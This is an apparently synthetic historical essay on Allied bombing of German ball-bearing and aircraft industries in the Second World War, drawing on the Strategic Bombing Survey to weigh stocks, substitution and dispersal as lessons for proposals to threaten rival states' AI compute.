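# Strategic bombing of war industry as a precedent for targeting AI compute

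## War potential, the bombing of industry and AI compute

Strategic bombing of war industry is the attempt to weaken a state's armed forces by destroying the factories, fuel plants and railways that supply them. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States bombed German ball-bearing, aircraft and oil plants for this purpose, along with most of Germany's large cities. An American commission, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (the Survey), then inspected German factories and their records to measure the results. Those results are relevant to artificial intelligence because some writers on national security now expect states to deter each other's AI programs by threatening sabotage, up to and including strikes on data centers. The reasoning behind such a strike resembles the wartime reasoning that destroying a facility would cut off the supply of something the enemy needed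 and eventually reduce its military power.

### Forces in being and war potential

A state's forces in being are its existing armed forces and the weapons and supplies they hold. Its war potential is the industry, fuel, materials and infrastructure it uses to produce and sustain military power.

In early 1944, American air forces attacked both Germany's existing fighter force and its capacity to build more fighters. Escort fighters, which had until then stayed close to the bombers, received new orders to seek out German fighters and engage them at every opportunity. This was an attack on forces in being. In the last week of February, American bombers also attacked war potential, dropping 3,636 tons of bombs on German aircraft plants, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). Shooting down a fighter weakened the German defense immediately,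 and often removed a pilot as well. Wrecking an assembly hall reduced the supply of new aircraft over the following weeks, and only if the lost production was not made up.

Bombing a plant may not weaken the army it supplies. The enemy may hold a stock of the product, find a substitute, move production to smaller sites, or repair the plant before the stock runs out. An attack on war potential therefore needs time to work. Early in the war, German leaders expected to overrun each country before production that was, in the Survey's words, "merely potential" could matter. They therefore wanted an air force ready to support a fast ground offensive and gave little thought to bombing industry. The plan succeeded until the Battle of Britain in 1940 and broke down in Russia, where the war dragged on.

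Writers on air power disagree about what to call attacks of this kind. Venable (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Strategic Attack*, reviews several definitions, including one that reserves "strategic" for attacks on a country's "warmaking potential" rather than its deployed forces. Venable, a historian at the US Air Force's staff college, prefers to classify attacks by the main effect planners want. She counts bombing a tank and bombing a tank factory as "operational", since both serve to defeat the enemy's army. An attack is strategic only if it is meant to act directly on political leaders, the population or the general economy. This is a useful reminder that bombing a factory is an indirect way of fighting an army. But it obscures the fact that losing a factory takes longer to weaken an army than losing a tank, which gives the enemy a chance to respond.

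### The industrial web

The American case for bombing industry took shape in the 1930s at the Air Corps Tactical School, at Maxwell Field in Alabama, where the army taught its air officers. Historians usually call it the industrial web theory. The instructors never set it out in a single document, so West (1999), in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, pieced it together from lecture notes, course texts and the papers of former instructors.

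Its starting point was that a modern army cannot fight without a constant supply of munitions, fuel and equipment, and that the industries providing them depend on one another. Major Muir Fairchild told his students in 1939 that the economy as a whole depends "upon the integrity and continued functioning of each one of its individual elements". War also leaves such an economy with little spare capacity. Fairchild cited the American mobilization of the First World War, when military orders on top of civilian demand caused fuel shortages, congested transport and labor unrest. If bombers destroyed a few well-chosen elements of an economy already at its limit, the failure ought to spread through the rest.

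Success then depended on choosing the right elements. Fairchild thought this was a job for economists, statisticians and technical experts, who should collect the information in peacetime. Most of the faculty also believed that bombers could get through any defense. They preferred industrial targets to direct attacks on civilians, partly on moral grounds and partly because they expected bombing a population to have only temporary effects and leave the capacity for war intact. They still hoped to break civilian morale by damaging the economy. *Vital and Vulnerable*, a chapter on two of Fairchild's lectures, describes the expected result as economic and social paralysis that would quickly deprive the population of the will and the means to resist.

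Venable objects in an earlier essay, *The Strategic Triangle*, that "industrial web" is too narrow a name for a theory with this double purpose. Fairchild spoke of attacking a "national structure" and claimed that the same bombs would reduce the enemy's capacity for war and put pressure on the population equally well. Venable finds that claim dubious. She also points out that the lecturers said little about how the people's misery would lead to a decision by their government.

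The premise that an enemy's economy would have little slack was just as questionable. Fairchild had reasoned from an American economy under strain. The Survey later found that much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war and had machines standing partly idle. The industrial web could still have weak points, but an economist in 1939 had no good way of knowing how much spare capacity surrounded each one.

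Former instructors carried the theory into official planning. Over nine days in the summer of 1941, they wrote AWPD-1 (named after the Air War Plans Division), an estimate of the air forces needed to defeat Germany. It listed 154 targets for bombers to destroy within six months. Electricity came first, followed by transportation, oil and aircraft factories. A revised plan a year later, AWPD-42, changed much of this order. It put the German air force first, to be attacked mainly through aircraft and engine factories, followed by submarine yards, transportation and electricity. Venable reads the change as a retreat from paralyzing a whole society toward the more traditional aim of cutting off an armed force's equipment at its source. The later plan also relied less on the theory, because bombing a fighter plant directly reduces the supply of aircraft to fighter squadrons, whereas bombing a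 power station has its effect through all the industries that use the power.

### From Casablanca to the Combined Bomber Offensive

Roosevelt, Churchill and their military chiefs met at Casablanca in January 1943 to settle the next stage of the war. They approved a directive ordering the British and American bomber commanders in Britain to pursue the "destruction and dislocation" of Germany's military, industrial and economic system, and to undermine German morale until the people's "capacity for armed resistance is fatally weakened". The directive also named specific target systems, which are groups of plants or facilities attacked together because they supply one product or service.

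The wording covered two different campaigns, and the command arrangements allowed both. The Joint Staff's *The Casablanca Conference* shows that American heavy bombers in Britain came under the strategic direction of the British Chief of the Air Staff, but the American commander kept the right to decide "technique and method". In practice, this let the Americans continue bombing by day.

The same records show that the chiefs identified oil as a weak point early on. They noted that Axis supplies were so tight that attacks on the Romanian oil fields and Germany's synthetic fuel plants would be "decidedly advantageous" as soon as other commitments allowed. Those commitments kept the bombers from a sustained attack on the synthetic plants until May 1944.

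In June 1943 the Allies issued the Combined Bomber Offensive plan to carry out the directive. Submarine construction had been the first priority, but it dropped down the list after Allied ships and patrol aircraft beat the U-boats at sea that spring. The German aircraft industry became the first priority, with ball bearings as a complementary target because so many machines needed them.

The overall Allied plan was to invade the Continent in the spring of 1944, and bombing was supposed to prepare the way, though some airmen believed that bombing alone could force Germany to surrender. The attack on war potential therefore had a deadline, because lost production would help the invading armies only if German units ran short before or during the fighting in France. The invasion also drew bombers away from industry. Venable, using the US Army Air Forces' own statistics, reports that 27 percent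 of their bomb tonnage in 1944 and 1945 fell on railway marshalling yards, 11.6 percent on airfields and 6.2 percent on aircraft factories.

### Day bombing, night bombing and accuracy

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) had tried industrial targets first. In 1940 it attacked German plants by day but stopped because of its losses. It then tried to bomb oil, aluminum and aircraft plants at night, but gave up because crews could not find them often enough. German cities were dark, and crews at high altitude had no visible landmarks to steer by (Devereaux 2022, *Strategic Airpower 101*). Crews could still find a city, and from 1942 the RAF sent very large forces against urban areas, beginning with a raid by a thousand aircraft on Cologne on the night of May 30. Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's bombers, wanted the government to state openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German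 workers, and that the destruction and deaths were not by-products of attempts to hit factories. By the Survey's estimate, the air war as a whole killed some 300,000 German civilians.

City bombing was an attack on war potential only in a loose sense. Factories usually stood on the edges of German cities, away from the worst of the damage, and before the autumn of 1944 production in the cities the Survey examined recovered substantially within a few weeks of a raid. The American method of attacking chosen plants in daylight is the closer precedent for a strike on a particular kind of facility.

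Daylight did not make that method precise. The Army Air Forces had trained some crews to a very high standard on practice ranges, which led to talk of "pickle barrel" bombing. Over Germany they met cloud, smoke screens, industrial haze and anti-aircraft fire, and German fighters forced them to fly in tight defensive formations. Each formation's bombs fell in a pattern, and only part of it could land on a small target. The rest fell on neighboring plants, houses or fields. The Survey found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets over the whole war fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The monthly figure peaked at 70 percent in February 1945.

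A target circle with a radius of 1,000 feet encloses about 72 acres, so a bomb could land inside it and still miss every important machine. On average, 20 of every 100 tons dropped landed inside the circle. The Allies could compensate by dropping more bombs, but they lacked the capacity to do this on a large scale until late in the war. They dropped 150,700 tons on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944 alone. The ball-bearing plants faced the small bomber force of 1943 and the oil plants the much larger one of 1944, so part of the difference in results comes from the weight of the attack rather than the nature of the industry.

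### The Survey

The US Secretary of War set up the Survey on November 3, 1944, at President Roosevelt's direction. Allied planners had argued for years over which targets to bomb, and they wanted lessons from Germany in time to use them against Japan. Its chairman, Franklin D'Olier, ran the Prudential insurance company. His vice-chairman came from the bank J.P. Morgan, and the directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the financier Paul Nitze. The Survey had places for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men.

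Few of the leading figures knew anything about bombing, and this was deliberate. According to *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008), the organizer told Nitze that he was looking for people who had had nothing to do with air power. Economists already working on targets had given them two ideas to test about the gap between damaging a plant and damaging an army. "Depth" was the time before the enemy's forces would feel a shortage. "Cushion" was the capacity of the enemy's military to absorb the loss of an industry's output.

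Survey teams followed closely behind the advancing troops because records could vanish within days. At each factory, they rounded up the managers, photographed the damage and went through the accounts. Four staff members were killed. The teams inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, questioned thousands of Germans, and recovered documents from barns, caves, a hen house and two coffins. Some team members interrogated Albert Speer, the armaments minister, for ten days, and he told them where to find his reports to Hitler. Speer had his own future to protect, so the plant records are stronger evidence than his testimony. The Survey used interviews largely to supplement and check the records. The European work filled about two hundred reports.

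The Survey has gaps. Its teams could not enter Soviet-held territory, so they did not examine plants there. The RAF statistics in the summary were still provisional. The Survey also concentrated on effects and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine complains, left out the operational context of commanders' decisions. Production records can show that output fell after a raid more easily than they can show what the army would have done with the missing goods, which is one reason historians still argue over the Survey's verdicts.

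### AI compute and the proposal to threaten it

AI compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house, power, cool and connect them. During training, the chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights can be copied like any other computer file. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question, writing software or analyzing an image.

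A strike on a data center could interrupt training, inference or both, but it would not destroy a finished model if a copy of the weights survived elsewhere. The owner could run that copy on any suitable chips that remained. Wartime products could not be copied this way, since each ball bearing went into one machine and each ton of fuel could be burned only once.

The best-known proposal for threatening compute is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) models on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state seeks dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state can expect this, none should try. The possible measures escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. *Superintelligence Strategy*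 argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and critics dispute whether the threat would deter anyone.

The Allies bombed factories to weaken an army they were about to fight, whereas a MAIM strike is mainly meant to stop a rival from building a future AI system. But the targeted chips may also run models that the rival's forces already use, in which case a strike would affect those forces too. How much it would weaken them depends on the same factors that decided the wartime cases, including the rival's reserves, its available substitutes and how soon it can rebuild.

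The Survey's officers cautioned against assuming that what had worked or failed over Germany would do the same under other conditions. Bombing accuracy in 1943 depended on the weapons of the time, while the effects of stocks, substitutes, dispersal and repair depended more on the industries under attack. Compute is a different industry, so we need to ask which wartime results apply to it, and whether a strike would weaken a rival's current forces or only slow what it builds next.

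## Ball bearings and the role of stocks and substitutes

A ball bearing is a ring of hard steel balls that lets a shaft turn in its housing with very little friction. World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids* notes that German manufacturers used bearings in equipment ranging from submarines to tank tracks, and that fighter aircraft relied on them especially heavily. Plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, so the town looked like the kind of weak point that the industrial web theory predicted. American bombers cut its output by about two-thirds in the late summer of 1943, but the Survey found no evidence that this measurably affected essential war production.

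### Why planners chose bearings

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked for a study of how fast bombing could wear down the German war effort and when the damage would be great enough for an invasion to succeed. The Committee of Operations Analysts, which took on the work, included a banker from J.P. Morgan, a military historian and several intelligence officers. It had no specialist in industrial engineering or management, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the air force's official history.

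The committee still sensibly tried to establish how little of each product the German forces could manage with and what stocks and substitutes they had. Because the bombing had to work before the invasion, it also tried to establish how long the loss of a plant would take to affect the forces at the front.

The committee's report of March 1943 ranked bearings second among targets, after fighter aircraft. Losing them would eventually affect every high-speed machine, and Schweinfurt was a concentrated target within bomber range. British and American economic experts believed that stockpiling bearings was impractical and that Germany had not done it. The committee therefore expected the effects of bombing to begin within about a month. The plan for the Combined Bomber Offensive listed targets whose destruction would remove 76 percent of German bearing production.

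The Survey later agreed that Germany could not fight without bearings and that the industry was heavily concentrated. But the planners misjudged the timing because they underestimated both how many bearings Germany already had and how many machines could do without them.

### The raids of August and October 1943

On August 17, 1943, the Eighth Air Force, the American heavy bomber force in Britain, sent 376 B-17s to Schweinfurt and to the Messerschmitt aircraft works at Regensburg. German fighters attacked both groups almost continuously, and the Americans lost 60 bombers, or 16 percent. The Survey counts 36 losses among the 200 bombers that attacked Schweinfurt, while *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives 24 for Schweinfurt and 36 for Regensburg. Someone probably transposed the two figures.

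Eighty high-explosive bombs hit Schweinfurt's two main bearing plants. The damage was worst at the Kugelfischer company, where the raid destroyed or damaged 663 machines. Kugelfischer's ball department made 140 tons of balls in July, 69 in August and 50 in September, and output did not begin to rise until November. The Survey puts Schweinfurt's total September production at 35 percent of the pre-raid level. The ball department's output fell to almost the same percentage, so the Survey's figure may describe that department rather than finished bearings from every plant in the town.

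The attackers' losses were even heavier in the second raid, on October 14. The Eighth sent 291 B-17s, and their escort had to turn back near Aachen. German fighters then attacked in waves, broke up the formations with rockets and picked off damaged bombers with gunfire. They shot down 28 bombers before they reached the target, and 228 bombed Schweinfurt. The Eighth lost 60 aircraft that day (62 by the Survey's count) and had to scrap 17 more. About 600 airmen died or became prisoners, according to Air University's *‘Black Thursday’*.

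The bombing was unusually accurate for the period, but only 143 of the 1,122 high-explosive bombs fell inside the factory area, and 88 of those hit buildings. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* ranks the raid as the most damaging of the sixteen on Schweinfurt's plants, yet the raid damaged only about 10 percent of the machines. Allied analysts, working from the visible destruction, estimated that Germany had lost more than half its capacity to make bearings, and Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt."

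The Americans did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. They had lost 148 bombers in six days and could not keep sending formations that deep into Germany before long-range escort fighters arrived. Many of their commanders also thought the job was done, but analysts at Britain's Ministry of Home Security judged in a review of November 18 that the plants were ready for "practically immediate re-attack". Two weeks before that review, the Allied planning committee had drafted its first plan for the next large offensive without including Schweinfurt, and it added the town only later.

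On February 24, 1944, 238 B-17s returned to Schweinfurt, and the RAF followed with a heavier raid that night. By then, one of the main bearing companies had moved 549 machines elsewhere, and Schweinfurt was only about 60 percent as valuable a target as it had been in October. Despite further attacks, German bearing production was back at its earlier level by the autumn of 1944.

### How Germany covered the loss

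Germany had a large stock of bearings, much of it in transit between the bearing plants and the factories that used them. Speer, the armaments minister, explained this in signed answers to Allied questions in July 1945, reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022). Bearings had been taking six to eight months to get from maker to user. After the raids, the Germans cut this to 14 days, and in what Speer called extreme cases, from three months to a few days. Factories could then use up bearings that would otherwise have spent months in depots and on railways.

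Engineers also reduced the need for ball bearings. Many machines could use a plain bearing instead, in which the shaft turns directly in a lubricated sleeve. After the August raid, the Germans looked for ways to replace scarce, high-grade bearings with simpler types or types in good supply. Speer put the saving at 50 to 60 percent in "different kinds of equipment". It is unclear whether he meant all German use or only the equipment that engineers had redesigned.

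Sweden and Switzerland supplied some finished bearings. Both countries were neutral, so the Allies could not bomb the factories there as they bombed Schweinfurt.

The plants recovered faster than the damage to their buildings suggested because, as the Survey found in most raids on factories, machine tools often survived when the buildings around them collapsed. Willy Messerschmitt, the aircraft manufacturer, told interrogators that whole buildings had fallen on his machines and done relatively little damage. His workers cleared the debris, stretched a tarpaulin over the rafters and restarted production. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes similar results at an aircraft plant in Gotha that American bombers hit in February 1944. The company lost more production to lifting girders off usable machines than to damage to the machines. Fire caused most of the real losses.

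Bombing destroyed or damaged 663 machine tools at Kugelfischer, but Germany had plenty of replacements. German firms kept machine tools for many years, while American firms replaced them quickly and held few in reserve. The American committee had assumed that German and American industry worked in much the same way. Germany also used machine tools ordered for new bearing plants to restore the old plants.

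The government appointed a commissioner named Kessler to direct the recovery and gave him unlimited priority in requisitioning men and materials. These powers were useful because German industry still had idle machines and underused labor in 1943. Kessler could take what he needed without stopping other essential production.

Two German witnesses disagreed about whether the air force ever ran short of ball bearings. Messerschmitt said that his company ran short of sheet metal, nuts and bolts at various times but never of ball bearings, according to the transcript on EUCMH (2022). Another witness, also quoted on EUCMH (2022), said that the industry recovered only "on a modified scale" and that bearings were among the shortages that delayed jet aircraft. The Survey checked the bearing industry's records and questioned the industries that used bearings, which is better evidence than either man's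 recollection. Still, the total supply could have been adequate while a new jet engine lacked one particular type.

### How long a stock lasts

A simple formula brings these factors together:

**T = S / (D − Q)**

T is the number of months until a shortage, S is the stock, D is monthly use and Q is the output that survives each month. If output equals or exceeds use, the stock never runs out. The planners of 1943 in effect assumed that the stock was close to zero and that monthly use could not fall.

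This calculation assumes that Germany's monthly use of bearings stays equal to its normal output before the raids. If Schweinfurt's half of production falls to 35 percent of its normal level and other plants carry on as before, total output is (0.5 × 0.35) + 0.5, or 67.5 percent of normal. The shortfall is 32.5 percent of a month's use, so one month's stock would cover it for about three months.

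Speer's delivery times provide a rough value for S. If every bearing takes six to eight months to reach its user, six to eight months' supply is in transit at any moment. Cutting the delivery time to half a month releases 5.5 to 7.5 months' supply, once only. Cutting it from three months to a few days, as happened in some cases, would release a little under three months' supply. The table gives the time to a shortage for each amount, first with use unchanged and then with use cut by 15 percent, an illustrative and deliberately modest figure.

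| Stock released, in months of normal use | Months to shortage, use unchanged | Months to shortage, use cut by 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 5.5 | 17 | 31 |
| 7.5 | 23 | 43 |

A small saving in bearings makes the stock last much longer because it reduces the gap between use and production by the full amount saved. Cutting use by 15 percent reduces the gap from 32.5 to 17.5 percent of original use, which nearly doubles the life of the stock. Cutting use by a third closes the gap. If Speer's saving of 50 to 60 percent had applied to all German use, the surviving plants could have met demand without drawing on the stock.

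These figures are approximate and depend on Speer's memory. The formula also holds surviving output constant, but the October raid reduced production again, and repair and dispersal then raised it, so the gap kept changing. More seriously, the formula treats all bearings as interchangeable, although a factory that has run out of aircraft-engine bearings cannot use truck bearings instead. Still, even the shortest time in the table, counted from the August raid, ends in mid-May 1944, and the planners had expected to see effects within a month.

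### Olson's argument about substitution

The American economist Mancur Olson drew a broader lesson from Schweinfurt in a 1962 article. The economic historian Mark Harrison explains the argument in a VoxEU column. Olson reasoned that bombing a factory is a tactical success, but it becomes a strategic success only if it reduces the enemy's fighting power. The enemy has every reason to prevent that by adapting.

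Olson disputed the planners' claim that ball bearings were essential, arguing that only some uses of a product are essential. He added that a rich economy normally puts most products to many other uses, and can give up the least valuable ones first when supply falls. Germany had been using a high proportion of its ball bearings where plain bearings would have served, so after the raids it could reserve its smaller supply for the machines that needed ball bearings. The government also moved workers and equipment from less important industries to rebuild bearing production.

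Olson criticized a method of analysis as well as a bombing plan. Economists often describe production with fixed ratios, in which each tank takes a set number of bearings. With fixed ratios and no stocks, losing 32.5 percent of the bearing supply would cut output of everything that contains a bearing by 32.5 percent. Olson objected that this result follows entirely from assuming at the start that substitution is impossible.

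He found the same pattern in British food supplies, which seem even less dispensable than bearings. Before the war Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour. By 1942 German submarines and other wartime pressures had cut food imports to about half their rate in the first months of the war, but calories consumed per person stayed roughly constant. Britain grew more of its own food and rationed luxuries, and it never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war.

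The evidence from Schweinfurt supports Olson, but it is a weaker test of his theory than it first appears. Even without any substitution, stocks could have covered a gap of 32.5 percent for most of a year. The raids therefore don't show how well the economy would have coped once the stock was gone. Substitution also disrupted industry. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that reorganizing German industry after the bombing of 1943 reduced production as much as the direct damage from the early raids did. The loss fell mainly on less important goods, which is why it did not appear as a shortage of weapons.

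Olson put limits on the argument. Substitution works best in a wealthy economy, which has many inessential uses to give up, and when an attack leaves part of the supply intact. He accepted that the later campaign against synthetic oil had gone beyond those limits.

### Speer and the missed follow-up

Speer thought the Allies had come close to a decisive success but did not follow it up in time. He told his interrogators that the Schweinfurt raids caused a "renewed crisis", and he had reported its full gravity to Hitler. The delay before the next attacks gave the Germans the time they needed to take precautions.

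He also said the Allies would have had to attack all the bearing plants at once, repeat the attack three or four times at two-week intervals, and then hit every rebuilding effort with two heavy raids every eight weeks. The whole effort would have had to last six months. He said armaments production would then have weakened materially over two months and stopped completely after about four.

The Allies were familiar with this principle. *Waging Economic Warfare London*, a memoir of the American economists who studied targets from Britain, reports that their chief had trained as an officer to follow up any breakthrough promptly and with maximum force. The Survey similarly concluded that the German bearing situation might have become critical if the Allies had followed up their two 1943 raids on Schweinfurt.

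Speer's timetable is harder to accept, partly because it conflicts with his other answers. If the Allies had stopped all production, Q would be zero and the stock would last between 3 and 7.5 months at normal rates of use. Halving use would double those times. Everything could therefore have come to a standstill after four months only if the stock was near the bottom of his range and there was little substitution. He may have been thinking of particular types of bearing, since he also said that some important areas of production would have stopped within two to eight weeks. He was answering from memory after the defeat, and he placed the first Schweinfurt raid in July instead of August.

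Bomber losses are a bigger problem. In another answer, Speer said that destroying the industry would have taken only "a small expenditure of effort". In September 1943 the Eighth Air Force had on average 373 heavy bombers and crews ready for combat. Four raids on Schweinfurt at two-week intervals, each with losses as heavy as the October raid's, would have destroyed 240 bombers in six weeks. Speer's plan also required simultaneous attacks on the other bearing plants, including those at Stuttgart, at Erkner near Berlin and at Steyr in Austria. Replacements would have made up some of the losses, but clouds would still have been a problem. The Allies had to wait until late February 1944 for the weather to stay clear long enough, over a wide enough area, for their next coordinated offensive.

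Speer and Olson were partly describing different attacks. Olson explained why Germany could absorb the loss of part of its bearing supply, while Speer described the loss of nearly all of it for months. According to the formula, if Germany could halve its total use, it could lose all of Schweinfurt and still meet its needs from the remaining plants. Even the Allied plan to eliminate 76 percent of production would then have taken almost a year to cause a shortage, assuming a stock of three months' normal use. With no reduction in use, the same plan would have caused a shortage in about four months, or in ten months if the stock was at the top of Speer's range.

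Prompt follow-up attacks might therefore have hurt the German forces before the invasion in June 1944, but only if the Allies had kept most of the industry out of action through the winter and German engineers had found few ways to save on bearings. The Eighth Air Force could not have sustained such a campaign in late 1943. By the time it had enough bombers and escorts, the Germans had reorganized the industry so thoroughly that, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, further attacks were bound to fail.

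## Aircraft plants and the dispersal of production

Germany roughly doubled its monthly aircraft output between February and July 1944, although American bombers were hitting the plants harder than ever. In the same months, its fighter force lost control of the sky over Germany. Judged by the air war, the bombing of the aircraft industry seems to have succeeded, even though it failed by the number of aircraft built. To explain this, we need to follow the aircraft from the factory to the squadron.

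### The attacks of 1943 and early 1944

In 1943 American bombers dropped 5,092 tons of bombs on 14 aircraft plants, most of which built airframes (the aircraft without its engine). The Survey traced the effect in the German air force's acceptance records. Acceptances of the Me-109, the standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July to 536 in September and 357 in December. Acceptances of the FW-190, the other main fighter, fell from 325 in July to 203 in December.

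Bomb damage caused only part of this drop. Some firms lost output while moving production to safer sites. Bad weather also prevented acceptance flights, so some finished fighters probably entered the figures late. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) gives 1,315 single-engine fighters for January 1944, more than twice the December total for the two types. Factories under attack could hardly have doubled their output in a month, so many of the fighters counted in January had probably been built earlier.

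Losses over Schweinfurt had stopped deep raids in October 1943. The bombers returned in strength on February 20, 1944, with fighter escort all the way to their targets. In six days they dropped 3,636 tons on 23 airframe plants and three engine plants. Karl Otto Saur, a senior official in Speer's armaments ministry, later estimated that bombing had damaged three-quarters of the main airframe factories by March 1. At individual plants, it damaged as much as 75 percent of the buildings and 30 percent of the machines and tools. From February to May, American bombers dropped about 25,300 tons on the industry, five times the 1943 total.

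Production still recovered within weeks. Acceptances in March exceeded January's, and the industry delivered 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 25,527 in 1943. Allied analysts missed most of the increase. They estimated that the industry built an average of 655 single-engine fighters a month in the first half of 1944, when the true figure was 1,581. As at Schweinfurt, they relied too heavily on the damage visible from the air.

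### Why output rose

Like much of German industry, airframe plants had idle capacity before the bombing, and the Survey's aircraft specialists put the excess at 100 percent or more. In theory, if bombers had destroyed half the plants, the other half could have kept up the old rate by working two shifts. The capacity stood idle because the air force had not asked for more aircraft. Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, recalled telling his superiors in 1942 that 360 fighters a month was absurdly few. The chief of the air staff answered that he did not know what he would do with more.

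Several firms built each main type of aircraft, using interchangeable parts. Workers assembled wings and tails on jigs, frames that hold the parts in position, and each firm checked its jigs against a master copy. In May 1944 bombers wrecked the plant at Posen that was Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies. The committee overseeing the FW-190 then supplied Focke-Wulf with identical tails from two other manufacturers' reserves while the company set up production elsewhere.

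Engine plants had less spare capacity, and both Speer and Göring told interrogators that the Allies should have bombed them first. The Eighth Air Force instead aimed about 60 percent of its aircraft-industry tonnage at airframe plants and only 20 percent at engine plants. The head of the German engine committee agreed that losing engines would have stopped production more surely. But he thought the usual 500-pound bombs were too light to do this, since many engine plants were multistory reinforced-concrete buildings. He reported that bombing had destroyed only about 5 percent of the engine industry's machine tools by September 1944.

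Much of the increase in early 1944 also came from decisions made in 1943. In August and October of that year, the Air Ministry adopted much larger fighter programs and ordered materials for them. The economic historian Adam Tooze points out in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that even the simplest fighter took six months to go from raw material to finished machine. Production of a fighter delivered in March 1944 had therefore begun the previous autumn. The raids of late 1943 had mainly hit final assembly, so parts and half-built aircraft had piled up at the earlier stages and could be finished once the assembly halls were working again.

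That task fell to the Fighter Staff (*Jägerstab*), an emergency body that Milch and Speer's ministry formed at the end of February 1944. Saur soon became its chief. The Fighter Staff raised the working week from 50 or 60 hours to 72 and gave those who worked it extra meat, cigarettes and cognac. Couriers rushed scarce parts between plants, and teams of experts stood ready in Berlin to travel to any factory that bombers had hit. The Fighter Staff also threatened to send managers who fell behind to the concentration camp at Dachau. By March fighter output was climbing at the rate the October program had scheduled to begin in January.

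The Survey's summary report gives the Fighter Staff considerable credit for the recovery. Tooze is more skeptical, partly because the Survey's interrogators relied heavily on Saur. Saur described a "total revolution" in aircraft production, but the Air Ministry had already obtained about 560,000 additional workers for the industry in 1943. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that his ministry had quietly transferred capacity from the tank industry. Saur's experts dismissed the Air Ministry's targets as unachievable in 1943, then adopted almost the same ones the following summer.

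The Survey's labor figures support Tooze. Each worker produced about 1.5 pounds of airframe a day in the summer of 1943 and 1.4 pounds in July 1944. If the longer week applied to the whole workforce, output per hour fell by roughly a fifth to a third. The Fighter Staff got more aircraft by using more labor and materials, without making the industry more efficient.

Saur also claimed to have cut the number of aircraft models from 45 to nine, and the summary report accepts that a reduction helped. But the Survey's aircraft specialists found that production records did not support his figures. Three basic designs already made up 74 percent of the aircraft built in 1944, so dropping rare models could not have freed much capacity. The number of versions of the main fighters doubled that year, from five to ten for the Me-109 and from four to eight for the FW-190.

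The industry shifted from bombers to fighters, which need less material, so the number of aircraft grew faster than the amount of manufacturing. The difference was small during the surge. Between February and July 1944, the number of aircraft rose by 109 percent and their total airframe weight by 98 percent.

### Workshops, forests and tunnels

In 1942 the German Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole industry. The high command disliked the plan because it was defensive, manufacturers objected to the cost, and nobody put it into effect. Focke-Wulf had already begun moving work east from Bremen after British raids in 1940 and 1941. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944. Saur planned to split 27 main airframe plants among 729 small ones, and the industry had occupied about 300 of these by the end of the war. Engine makers spread 51 plants over 249 sites between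 April and August 1944.

Before moving, a firm usually worked extra shifts to build up enough parts to keep final assembly going during the move. Its workers then moved with their machines into textile mills, car barns and similar buildings. The dispersal plan provided at least two sources for every part so that no single raid could stop production.

Dispersal cannot explain why output was higher in March than in January, because most of the moves had barely begun and each one normally reduced output at first. But it made the industry much harder to attack from the summer onward. Allied intelligence lost track of many plants, and the Survey's aircraft specialists concluded that by then direct attack could hardly have reduced Germany's capacity to build aircraft.

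Messerschmitt hid some of its workshops in forests. One near Augsburg had 21 wooden buildings under the trees, with green roofs, and 845 workers there made wings and other sections of the Me-262 jet fighter. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory. The company compared one of these sites with an underground plant for the Survey:

| | Forest factory | Underground plant |
|---|---|---|
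| Working area completed | 60,000 sq ft, as planned | 27,000 of 45,000 sq ft |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost in reichsmarks | 700,000 | 4,076,000 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Each square foot of working area cost about 13 times as much underground. The tunnels and mines also depended on outside services. Daimler-Benz moved engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where work suffered whenever bombs hit the local power stations. Damp air corroded the machine tools, and falling rock killed workers. The managers concluded that an underground plant could function under air attack only if it had its own power, water, forge and foundry. Most underground plants started too late to add much to output. Messerschmitt's largest underground plant, which was to build 1,000 jets a month by the end of 1945, had scarcely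 begun work when the war ended.

The industry relied on forced labor above and below ground. In October 1944 its workforce was 52 percent German and 36 percent foreign, and the other 12 percent were prisoners of war and Jews. Some of the foreigners had volunteered, but the Germans had coerced many. In March 1944 Heinrich Himmler told Milch that 36,000 concentration camp prisoners were working in air force production and that he hoped to raise the number to 90,000. Prisoners at Flossenbürg and Mauthausen made parts for Messerschmitt's Regensburg plant, and by that summer they produced an estimated 35 percent of the output credited to the plant. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg and its subcamps. From May the Fighter Staff also sought Hungarian Jews whom the SS had selected at Auschwitz for work. Tooze considers this labor an important part of the Fighter Staff's record but does not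 think it can explain most of the rise in output.

### What dispersal cost

Moving a plant could reduce production more than bombing it. BMW lost about 600 engines to two raids in 1943 on its main engine plant, near Munich. In June 1944 the company began moving to a railway tunnel in Alsace. It finished in September, as the Allied armies approached, and had to move back to scattered sites around Munich. The Survey put the loss at several thousand engines, though it could not separate the effect of the moves from that of another raid in May. Junkers lost three months of production when it moved its engine work into tunnels at Nordhausen.

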